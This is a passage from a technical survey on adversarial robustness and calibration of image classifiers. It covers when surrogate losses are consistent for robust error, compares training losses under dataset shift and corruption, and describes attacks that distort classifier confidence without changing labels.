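Now suppose that $f(x)$ is $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker moves every input of the first class to a point where the output is negative, and every input of the second class to the centre. The classifier gets every attacked input wrong, so its robust error is 1. But the margin on each attacked input is $-1/n$, so the attacked log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{1/n})$, which tends to $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, as $n$ grows. No classifier can have an attacked log loss below $\ln 2$, because no forecast for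 a fair coin has a lower expected log loss, even without an attack.

| Output | Log loss under attack | Brier loss under attack | Spherical loss under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 0.500 | −0.707 | 1/2 |
| ±1/10 | 0.744 | 0.551 | −0.671 | 1 |
| ±1/100 | 0.698 | 0.505 | −0.704 | 1 |
| ±1/1000 | 0.694 | 0.501 | −0.707 | 1 |

The losses change smoothly with the output, while the error depends only on its sign. At $n = 100$ the forecasts are 0.4975 and 0.5025, and each of these losses is almost the same for them as for a forecast of 0.5. The log loss is still lower for a constant output of 0.1 (0.694) than for outputs that switch between 0.1 and −0.1 (0.744). But this gap narrows as the outputs shrink, and the difference in robust error does not.

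This is a counterexample for any symmetric strictly proper loss that falls as the margin grows. When the classes are equally likely, the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of one half, or a margin of 0. The attacked margin of $-1/n$ tends to 0, so the attacked loss tends to that lowest value. Symmetry only simplifies the argument. All the forecasts approach one half, so the attacked loss approaches its minimum for any strictly proper loss that is continuous near one half.

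TRADES fails on the same example. At $n = 10$, the KL divergence between the two forecasts is 0.005, so with $\beta = 6$ the total loss is 0.724. At $n = 100$ the total loss is 0.693, and the robust error is still 1.

The example depends on how one scores an output of exactly 0. Meunier and colleagues objected that some earlier papers counted it as an error for both classes. Under that rule, a constant output of 0 would have an error rate of 1 when the two classes are equally likely, and no convex loss would be consistent even without an attacker. Here 0 counts as a prediction of the second class, so the failure comes from the attack alone.

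### A test for any loss

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the counterexample is the only obstacle. Their theorem covers two-class problems and any loss $\phi$ on the margin that is continuous, never negative, never increasing, and tends to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is consistent for robust error on every data distribution exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-\alpha)\right] < \phi(0)$$

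The left side is the lowest expected loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, so the condition requires some nonzero output to give a lower expected loss there than an output of 0. The log loss fails this condition because both sides are 0.693, which agrees with the counterexample.

The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{m})$, is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. The ramp loss is 1 for margins below −1, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and is 0 for larger margins.

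| Loss | Lowest expected loss on a 50/50 input | Loss at margin 0 | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Brier loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Square loss, codes ±1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid, shifted right by 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | Yes |
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Ramp, shifted right by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

This theorem doesn't cover square loss, which rises again beyond a margin of 1, but square loss is convex, so Meunier and colleagues' result rules it out. The Brier loss applied to softmax probabilities isn't convex in the margin, so the results on convex losses don't cover it, but the test above does.

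The shifted ramp loss is 1 for every margin up to 0 and reaches 0 at a margin of 2. In the counterexample, the classifier with outputs of $\pm 1/n$ has an attacked ramp loss of 1 for every $n$, so it never approaches the minimum of 1/2. A classifier that always outputs 2 attains that minimum, with a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other. A constant output of 0 has an average loss of 1, although its robust error is the best possible, so the ramp loss penalizes indecision even when it does not increase robust error.

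For the shifted ramp, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the excess robust error is at most the excess attacked loss, with no square root. The ramp loss is at least as large as the error count at every input, so the attacked ramp loss is at least the robust error. The two quantities also have the same minimum, and subtracting it from both gives the bound. Frank and Niles-Weed left similar bounds for other losses as an open problem.

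### The price in probabilities

When the classes are equally likely, a strictly proper loss has its best forecast at one half, which puts the output on the decision threshold. But a loss that passes the test must keep the best output away from that threshold. So no continuous strictly proper loss can be consistent for robust error on every distribution.

A network can minimize the shifted ramp loss without learning how probable each class is. Any output of 2 or more minimizes the expected loss, whether the true probability of the first class is 0.6 or 0.99. If the network outputs exactly 2 for an input with each probability, softmax assigns the first class a probability of 0.88 on both. Temperature scaling can't separate the two inputs afterwards, because their outputs are identical. The shifted sigmoid is worse in this respect, since its best output is infinite on every input.

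The shifted ramp is also hard to train with because it is flat for all negative margins. An attacked image that the network misclassifies therefore contributes no gradient, and there are many such images early in adversarial training.

### Linear models and label noise

Before the general theorems, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear classifiers whose weights have length 1. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\gamma$ can lower such a classifier's margin by $\gamma$, so the robust error counts every margin of $\gamma$ or less. They asked whether a loss is consistent at each input separately, a weaker property than full consistency. (This field calls it calibration, but it has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities.)

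No convex loss on the margin has this property. When an input is equally likely to belong to either class, the expected loss of a convex $\phi$ is lowest at a margin of 0, which is inside the band of margins that an attacker can flip. The published 2020 version defined the property incorrectly and also claimed that it always implies full consistency. The corrected version withdraws that claim but keeps the main results.

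Bao and colleagues also show when convex losses can target robust error. Suppose that the probabilities of the two classes differ by at least $\xi$ at every input, that is, $|2\eta - 1| \ge \xi$. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, then works for any positive $\xi$. The log loss works if $\xi > \tanh(\gamma/2)$, because the output that minimizes it, the log-odds, has to be larger than $\gamma$ in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the more likely class must have a probability above about 0.525 at every input.

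### When the data are fixed

A loss can fail on one distribution and still work on another. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, every margin loss that is consistent for ordinary error is also consistent under attack. This covers any problem in which the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an exact condition for overlapping classes when the inputs have a probability density, which rules out data concentrated on isolated points. A loss that fails the general test, such as the log loss, is consistent for such a distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. This means that for any two classifiers with the lowest robust error, every classifier that matches both wherever they agree also has the lowest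 robust error.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the two classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and has a robust error of 0.31. This classifier is essentially unique, so the log loss is consistent. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the same threshold has a robust error of 0.69, and the best classifiers are the two that always predict one class, each with an error of 0.5. The threshold classifier lies between these two but isn't best, so the log loss is not consistent. The change happens at $\varepsilon = 1$, half the distance between the means. Consistency fails in the ball counterexample for the same reason.

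If the two bell curves have the same mean and different widths, the best classifier under attack is essentially unique for every $\varepsilon$. Frank cites another distribution for which it is not unique for any positive $\varepsilon$, even though the best classifier without an attack is unique. Researchers do not yet know which well-behaved distributions have a unique best classifier under attack, especially with more than one input dimension.

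### Real data and measured differences

Frank calls the original counterexample atypical, and ordinary image benchmarks don't resemble it much. Most CIFAR-10 images have one clear label, and an attacker limited to 8/255 usually can't turn one class into another. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their label, which suggests some overlap, but the bell-curve example shows that overlap alone doesn't break consistency. A failure of consistency is more plausible where labels are close to 50/50 and the attack is large compared with the distance between classes, as it might be for half-filled bubbles on a ballot.

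The theorems also can't explain a difference between cross-entropy, the Brier loss and square loss, because all three fail the same test. The small gains from squared error in adversarial training must have another cause. At most, the theorems could explain why a shifted ramp or sigmoid beats a convex loss. Bao and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained to distinguish the MNIST digit 0 from each of the other nine digits. They shifted every loss by 0.5 and used $\gamma = 0.1$. The table gives the robust error in percent.

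| Loss | 0 against 1 | 0 against 5 | 0 against 8 | Average of all nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ramp | 3.4 | 23.3 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 1.7 | 34.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Shifted hinge (convex) | 8.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Shifted logistic (convex) | 32.1 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 28.6 |

The logistic loss did much worse than the others. But the hinge loss beat the sigmoid on seven of the nine pairs, even though the theorem favours the sigmoid. The ramp that did best doesn't meet the corrected condition either, since at $\gamma = 0.1$ it would need a shift between 0.9 and 1.1. So the results don't match which losses meet the condition. On artificial data with many uncertain labels near the boundary, however, both convex losses failed to approach the lowest robust error, as the theory suggests.

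Consistency over all possible classifiers may matter little in practice, because neural networks are a limited class of models and training data are finite. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, bounds how far a model's error is from the best in its class in terms of how far its surrogate loss is from the best in that class. Under attack, and with mild assumptions on the class, no useful bound of this kind exists for convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid, but Zhong derives bounds for the shifted ramp. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) also points out that characterizing consistency doesn't show how quickly the error falls.

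Zhong also derives guarantees for smooth adversarial versions of a family of multi-class losses that includes cross-entropy. In results averaged over three runs, these losses beat a 2020 implementation of TRADES on clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting. The comparison replaced the whole training objective, so it doesn't show that consistency caused the gain.

A strictly proper loss can also rank two imperfect networks differently from their robust error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. No strictly proper loss has this form. The result also holds when there is no attack.

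For example, suppose one network classifies every attacked input correctly, but only by a margin of 0.001. Its log loss under attack is 0.693. Another network is wrong on 99% of attacked inputs by a margin of 0.001 and right on the rest by a margin of 10, yet its log loss is lower, at 0.687. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with lower cross-entropy under their attack had the higher classification error. Lower cross-entropy on attacked test images therefore isn't enough to show that one network is more robust than another.

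## Accuracy and calibration under common corruptions

Masked gradients cannot inflate the results of a corruption test, but calibration is harder to judge. Corruption usually lowers a classifier's accuracy more than its confidence, so any loss that lowers confidence everywhere will look better calibrated on corrupted images, even if the classifier's confidence scores are no better at separating correct predictions from mistakes. In studies from 2020, 2025 and 2026, some common alternatives to cross-entropy made slightly fewer errors on unfamiliar images, but temperature scaling removed much of their calibration advantage.

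### Nine ways to train the same network

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They tuned each objective separately on 50,046 held-out training images.

- **Softmax cross-entropy** is the baseline.
- **Sigmoid cross-entropy** treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the log losses.
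- **Label smoothing** replaces the one-hot label $y$ with $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha/K$, which gives every class a small share of the probability.
- **Logit penalty** adds $\beta\lVert z \rVert^2$ to cross-entropy, which discourages large logits.
- **Logit normalization** rescales the logits to a fixed length $1/\tau$ before the softmax.
- **Cosine softmax** computes each logit from the angle between the image's features and the weight vector of the class. The logit is the cosine of that angle divided by $\tau$, plus a constant for the class.
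- **Dropout** randomly sets some of the features to zero before the last layer during training.
- **Extra weight decay** puts a stronger penalty on the weights of the last layer.
- **Squared error** compares the raw outputs with a target of 60 for the true class and 0 for the others, and gives the true class nine times the weight.

Softmax and sigmoid cross-entropy are both strictly proper. Sigmoid outputs need not sum to one, so Kornblith and colleagues rescaled them before measuring calibration. Dropout, extra weight decay, logit normalization and cosine softmax keep cross-entropy as the loss on the forecast and change the network or its weights. Logit normalization fixes the length of the logit vector, but this hardly limits confidence. At a length of about 17, the shortest Kornblith and colleagues tried, a network with 1,000 classes can give one class a probability above 0.9999.

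Label smoothing is not a proper loss. If the true probability of a class is $q_k$, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the best forecast for a class with true probability 1 is 0.9001. The logit penalty shifts the best forecast only slightly, to $p_k = q_k - 2\beta z_k$, where $z_k$ is the logit. At $\beta = 0.0006$, one of the values in their search, the best forecast for such a class is about 0.987.

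The weighted squared error distorts the outputs in the opposite direction. For a class with a true probability of 0.5, the best output is 54 out of 60, because errors on the true class are weighted nine times as heavily as errors on the other classes. The probability can be recovered by inverting the formula, but not by applying a softmax or dividing by 60.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Kornblith and colleagues then tested the networks on five variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error, so lower is better. The other test columns give accuracy in percent.

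| Loss | ImageNet | V2 | A | Sketch | R | C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 65.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 36.8 | 75.9 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 65.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 75.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 65.9 | 3.3 | 22.6 | 36.6 | 74.6 |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 65.8 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 37.7 | 74.1 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 65.4 | 3.1 | 23.0 | 37.2 | 74.5 |
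| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 65.8 | 4.5 | 22.8 | 38.1 | 74.3 |
| Logit normalization | 77.8 | 65.8 | 4.8 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 73.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 65.8 | 4.6 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 72.5 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 65.3 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 36.3 | 74.6 |

The alternative losses beat softmax cross-entropy in 38 of 40 comparisons, with sigmoid cross-entropy and squared error on ImageNet-R as the exceptions. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so most of these differences are not due to chance, but they are small. Changing the loss moved the ImageNet-C score by at most 3.4 points, and all nine networks still made more than 70% as many errors as AlexNet.

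Part of the gain on corrupted images comes from better accuracy in general. Cosine softmax made about 4% fewer errors than softmax cross-entropy on clean images and about 4.5% fewer on ImageNet-C. But clean accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between losses. Sigmoid cross-entropy matched cosine softmax on clean images but reduced errors on ImageNet-C by less than 2%. Squared error reduced them by the same amount, although it was barely better than softmax cross-entropy on clean images. Kornblith and colleagues do not report the relative version of the score.

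The gains on ImageNet-A need more caution because Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built that set from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which gives an advantage to networks that make different mistakes. Networks trained with different losses do make different mistakes. Kornblith and colleagues found that when two networks both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class more often if they had been trained with the same loss. The networks trained with squared error agreed least with the rest.

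Data augmentation can also produce gains of this size. On clean ImageNet, a stronger augmentation method called AutoAugment raised the accuracy of networks trained with softmax cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised it to 78.0%. AutoAugment also improved networks trained with alternative losses. Combining two alternative losses brought no meaningful gain over using one of them, which suggests that the alternatives work in similar ways.

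### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues trace the common effect to the last layer of features. They measure how tightly each class clusters with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between two images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. A value of 0 means that two images of the same class are as far apart as any two images, and a value of 1 means that all images of a class point in the same direction.

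| Loss | Class separation $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.427 |
| Dropout | 0.461 |
| Logit normalization | 0.517 |
| Extra weight decay | 0.572 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 |
| Squared error | 0.845 |

Every alternative separates the classes more than softmax cross-entropy does. Among the first eight losses in the table, those with more separation tend to do better on ImageNet-C (rank correlation 0.90). Squared error has by far the highest separation but only an average ImageNet-C score, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.64. Nine losses are too few to establish that separation improves ImageNet-C scores, and clean accuracy also varies with separation.

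An experiment with cosine softmax is another reason not to attribute better accuracy to separation. Raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.04 increased separation from 0.236 to 0.562 and clean accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%. Raising it further to 0.08 increased separation to 0.770 but left accuracy unchanged.

High separation also makes a network's features less useful for classifying other classes. Kornblith and colleagues froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on eight other datasets. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 60.3% with features from softmax cross-entropy and 15.3% with features from squared error. The tightly clustered features had lost the differences within each ImageNet class that the new task needed. This loss matters less under corruption because the classes stay the same.

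Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained with different losses, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment, and found consistent differences only in the last third. The earlier layers, which process the noise or blur first, were similar whatever the loss. That may be one reason the gains under corruption are modest.

### Calibration on clean ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues measured calibration only on clean test images, for all the losses except squared error. They computed the log loss and ECE before and after fitting a temperature on the held-out training images. Each value is an average over three networks.

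| Loss | Log loss | ECE | Log loss, scaled | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.981 | 0.073 | 0.917 | 0.027 |
| Label smoothing | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.941 | 0.044 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.944 | 0.044 | 0.914 | 0.019 |
| Extra weight decay | 0.976 | 0.081 | 0.908 | 0.038 |
| Dropout | 0.971 | 0.074 | 0.905 | 0.031 |
| Logit penalty | 1.041 | 0.090 | 0.995 | 0.055 |
| Logit normalization | 0.965 | 0.069 | 0.949 | 0.049 |
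| Cosine softmax | 0.912 | 0.066 | 0.895 | 0.043 |

Label smoothing has by far the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling, softmax cross-entropy has both a lower ECE and a lower log loss. The ECE of the label-smoothing networks rises from 0.016 to 0.044, which can happen because the temperature is chosen to minimize log loss rather than ECE. Their log loss improves by only 0.006, so a single temperature had little left to correct.

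Cosine softmax had the lowest log loss both before and after scaling, partly because it was more accurate. The logit penalty was among the more accurate methods but had the worst calibration, so high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration.

### Losses that lower confidence

Two other modifications of cross-entropy are popular for improving calibration. Entropy regularization adds $\alpha \sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ to the loss, which rewards spread-out forecasts. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class $c$:

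$$-(1-p_c)^\gamma \ln p_c$$

Label smoothing and focal loss are not proper (Horowitz and Gal, 2026, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*), and entropy regularization also moves the best forecast away from the true probability. For a problem with two classes, the table gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss when the more likely class has a true probability of 0.9 or 0.99.

| Loss | True probability 0.9 | True probability 0.99 |
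|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Entropy regularization, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing and entropy regularization | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.65 | 0.78 |

With unlimited data, focal loss would produce a badly underconfident classifier. It can still improve calibration in practice because trained networks are often overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been.

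Horowitz and Gal's results show this. They trained networks on images, text and tabular data, and chose each method's settings by the log loss on validation data. The next table gives the ECE in percent, computed over bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the log loss after temperature scaling. Covertype and Jannis are tabular datasets.

| Task | ECE: cross-entropy | ECE: focal | ECE: smoothing | Scaled log loss: cross-entropy | Scaled log loss: focal | Scaled log loss: smoothing |
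|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.45 | 0.93 | 3.93 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 8.18 | 1.81 | 3.27 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.75 | 3.19 | 4.73 | 1.442 | 1.495 | 1.456 |
| Covertype | 1.13 | 14.24 | 3.21 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.259 |
| Jannis | 1.64 | 14.35 | 1.45 | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.716 |

Focal loss reduced ECE on all three image tasks, where networks trained with cross-entropy were overconfident. On the two tabular tasks, cross-entropy networks were already well calibrated, and focal loss raised ECE to about 14%. After temperature scaling, focal loss gave a lower log loss than cross-entropy only on the CIFAR tasks. The difference was smaller than the spread between runs on CIFAR-10, but about 5% on CIFAR-100, where focal loss improved the forecasts beyond a change of scale.

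After scaling, label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy on all five tasks, although it did better on some others. On a set of newsgroup posts, for example, its scaled log loss was 0.636, compared with 0.731 for cross-entropy.

On clean images, the gap in ECE between the best and worst training methods across the CIFAR experiments was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. From these results, Horowitz and Gal conclude that a single temperature can recover much of the ECE advantage of methods that lower confidence directly.

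### Calibration under real shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested the same kinds of losses under natural dataset shifts, training 420 networks on eight tasks. The shifts included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, wildlife photographs from new locations, and drawings in place of photographs. They chose natural shifts over synthetic corruptions because earlier work had found that results on synthetic shifts do not always hold on realistic ones. For the same reason, their results may not hold for synthetic corruptions such as fog or noise.

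The study compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularization, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularization. It used the same smoothing and entropy regularization strengths for every dataset, because a practitioner cannot tune a loss on data from a shift that has not happened yet. For networks trained from scratch, the results were averaged over six architectures.

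Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the best probabilities on shifted data, with the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier loss on six. On two of the tasks, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone, and no loss was consistently more accurate than the others. Kornblith and colleagues found differences in accuracy, but most were around a percentage point or less, and they tuned each loss separately.

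Roschewitz and colleagues then applied several corrections, including temperature scaling, to every network after training. After these corrections, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and nearly all the differences between losses were statistically insignificant. They therefore advise that a special training loss is unnecessary for anyone who corrects the probabilities after training.

Their most effective correction for a single network was to fit the temperature on validation images mixed with unrelated photographs of textures. They added about a tenth as many textures as validation images and labeled each one with equal probability for every class. This lowered the calibration error on shifted data for every training loss, even on medical tasks. With this addition, ordinary temperature scaling was at least as good as a more elaborate method designed for shifts. Even without correction,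 the networks trained with smoothing and entropy regularization were about as well calibrated on shifted data as any network corrected this way.

Both approaches could worsen calibration on ordinary data. On five of the eight tasks, lower calibration error on shifted data tended to go with higher error on ordinary data, and the corrections that used texture images sometimes made ordinary calibration substantially worse. One would expect this pattern if the methods mainly lower confidence everywhere.

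Two other changes greatly improved calibration under shift, whatever the loss. One was fine-tuning foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of images) instead of training networks from scratch. The other was averaging the predictions of three networks. Averaging lowers confidence most where the networks disagree, so it can adjust to unfamiliar images, unlike a fixed reduction in confidence. Adding texture images to the calibration data often made the averaged predictions less well calibrated under shift, perhaps because they no longer needed the extra reduction in confidence.

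### What one temperature can correct

A hypothetical two-class classifier shows why lowering confidence on all images improves calibration on corrupted images but worsens it on clean ones. The classifier is right on 95% of clean images and gives its chosen class a probability of 0.98 each time. Under fog, its accuracy falls to 75%, but its confidence falls only to 0.93. The table shows its confidence after multiplying its logits by an inverse temperature $\beta$, along with the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

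| Choice of $\beta$ | Confidence, clean | Gap, clean | Confidence, fog | Gap, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.98 | +3.0 | 0.93 | +18.0 |
| 0.76 (fitted on clean images) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.88 | +12.6 |
| 0.65 (clean images plus a tenth as many unrelated ones) | 0.93 | −2.3 | 0.84 | +9.4 |
| 0.42 (fitted on foggy images) | 0.84 | −11.1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the classifier also gives unrelated images a confidence of 0.93. A temperature fitted on clean images removes the calibration error on those images and about a third of the error under fog. Adding unrelated images to the fitting set reduces the error under fog further but makes the classifier slightly underconfident on clean images. No single temperature can calibrate the classifier on both clean and foggy images, because its confidence falls less than its accuracy under fog.

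Label smoothing and focal loss can have the same effect as moving down this table. If a network trained with cross-entropy is in the first row and one trained with label smoothing is in the third, the label-smoothed network has about half the ECE under fog, but its confidence may be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Setting each network's temperature to the value that works best on clean images would put both in the same row.

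Comparing raw ECE on corrupted images therefore can't distinguish better uncertainty estimates from lower confidence overall. A better test is to fit each network's temperature on clean images and then compare the log loss or Brier loss on corrupted ones. If one network still does better, its training loss has improved either its accuracy or the way its confidence varies from image to image. Roschewitz and colleagues came close to this test on natural shifts by measuring the Brier loss after temperature scaling, and found no consistent winner.

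### A gain that keeps cross-entropy

Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal, keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty when similar training images get different forecasts. After an initial period of training, it links each image to the 10 others whose features point in the most similar directions. It then penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average KL divergence of two forecasts from their midpoint) between the forecasts of linked images.

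The penalty is lowest when all linked images have the same forecast, right or wrong, so the method relies on the main loss to pull the forecasts toward the true probabilities. This is why Horowitz and Gal chose a strictly proper loss. With label smoothing or focal loss instead, linked images could share a biased forecast.

Their analysis also shows that the penalty can't remove an error that linked images share. Suppose the true probability of a correct prediction is 0.8 for each of two linked images. If the network's confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, averaging them removes both errors. If they are 0.95 and 0.85, averaging gives 0.90 for both, and the shared overconfidence of 0.10 remains. Temperature scaling is suited to correcting this shared error, so the two methods can complement each other.

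In all eleven of Horowitz and Gal's experiments, the penalty gave a lower log loss than plain cross-entropy on clean data, both before and after temperature scaling. The gains were 4% to 12% on images before scaling and about 1% or less on tables and text. When they corrupted the test images, the penalized networks were more accurate than the cross-entropy networks in all five image experiments and had lower log loss and ECE in four. In those four, the penalized networks were also more accurate than networks trained with any other method, including label smoothing and focal loss. Lower confidence alone cannot explain the higher accuracy, at least when the order of the classes stays the same.

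### The missing Brier comparison

None of these three studies trained a network with the Brier loss. Roschewitz and colleagues and Horowitz and Gal used it only to evaluate forecasts, while Kornblith and colleagues applied squared error to raw outputs. Sarkar compared proper losses under corruption, but on Digits, a set of very small images of handwritten numerals.

Brier training tends to produce smaller logits, so in a larger test a Brier-trained network would probably have a lower raw ECE on corrupted images than a cross-entropy network, for the same reason that label smoothing lowers ECE. Unlike label smoothing, the Brier loss is strictly proper, so the lower confidence would come from how training proceeds rather than from a biased target.

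## Attacks on the probabilities instead of the label

Robust accuracy counts an image as safe if the attack doesn't change the predicted class, even if it changes the probability. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.80, which is a logit margin of 1.39, and an attacker can lower the margin by at most 1. The strongest attack lowers the probability to 0.595. The label stays the same, so robust accuracy doesn't change, but the log loss rises from 0.22 to 0.52 and the Brier loss from 0.08 to 0.33.

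The worst-case score does reflect this damage. It is the highest loss that the attacker can cause on each test image, averaged over the test set. Adversarial training minimizes the same quantity on training images. The score works with any network and any proper score. Real attacks miss some of the worst inputs, so a measured worst-case score is a lower bound on the true one. To separate damage to the probabilities from wrong labels, researchers often require the attack to leave the predicted class unchanged.

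Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) under attack needs more care, because ECE is not an average of per-image losses. One runs a specified attack on every test image and then computes ECE from the new confidences. The result depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose the two-class network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.80 on every image and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The attacker can move each margin by 1 in either direction, which is too little to change any label.

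| Attack | Confidence | Log loss | Brier loss | ECE | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 80% |
| Lower confidence everywhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Raise confidence everywhere | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Lower it when right, raise it when wrong | 0.60 or 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 80% |

The last attack does by far the most damage, but the attacker must know which predictions are right. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, call it the maximum miscalibration attack. They also define a random-confidence attack, which moves the confidence of each prediction toward a randomly chosen value. This attack does less damage in theory, but the resulting confidences look more plausible.

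The maximum miscalibration attack can't lower the confidence of a correct prediction among $K$ classes below $1/K$ without changing the label, and it can't raise the confidence of a wrong one above 1. The highest ECE it can cause at accuracy $q$ is therefore $q(1 - 1/K) + (1-q) = 1 - q/K$, which is 0.905 for a ten-class network with 95% accuracy.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes to the input can disrupt a classifier's uncertainty estimates. Their attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient of the predicted class's probability, lowering that probability if the prediction is right and raising it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves it and tries again. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when the attacker knows the network. Accuracy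 was 76.01% in every row.

| Largest change per pixel (0 to 1 scale) | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.963 | 0.336 |
| 0.00005 | 1.037 | 0.371 |
| 0.0005 | 1.639 | 0.562 |
| 0.005 | 3.237 | 0.718 |

A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the image in that format would round it away. With changes of up to 0.005, a little over one step, another network, EfficientNet-B0, was wrong on almost all of the 20% of predictions it was most confident in. That would defeat a system that acts on confident predictions and sends the rest to a person. The attacker needs the true labels, but Galil and El-Yaniv point out that another accurate model could supply them.

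### Why adversarial training might lower confidence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training protects the probabilities as well as the label. Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class at some input, and $\alpha$ the network's forecast there before any attack. Suppose an attack can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by $\beta$. The expected cross-entropy under attack is

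$$-z\ln(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\ln(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

This forecast is closer to one half than $z$ is. If $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best forecast is 0.74. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.54 when it is the first class and to 0.06 when it is the second. These probabilities are in the ratio 9 to 1, which matches the true odds. The entropy of the forecast, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is 0.57, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. Entropy is zero for a certain forecast and highest for a uniform one.

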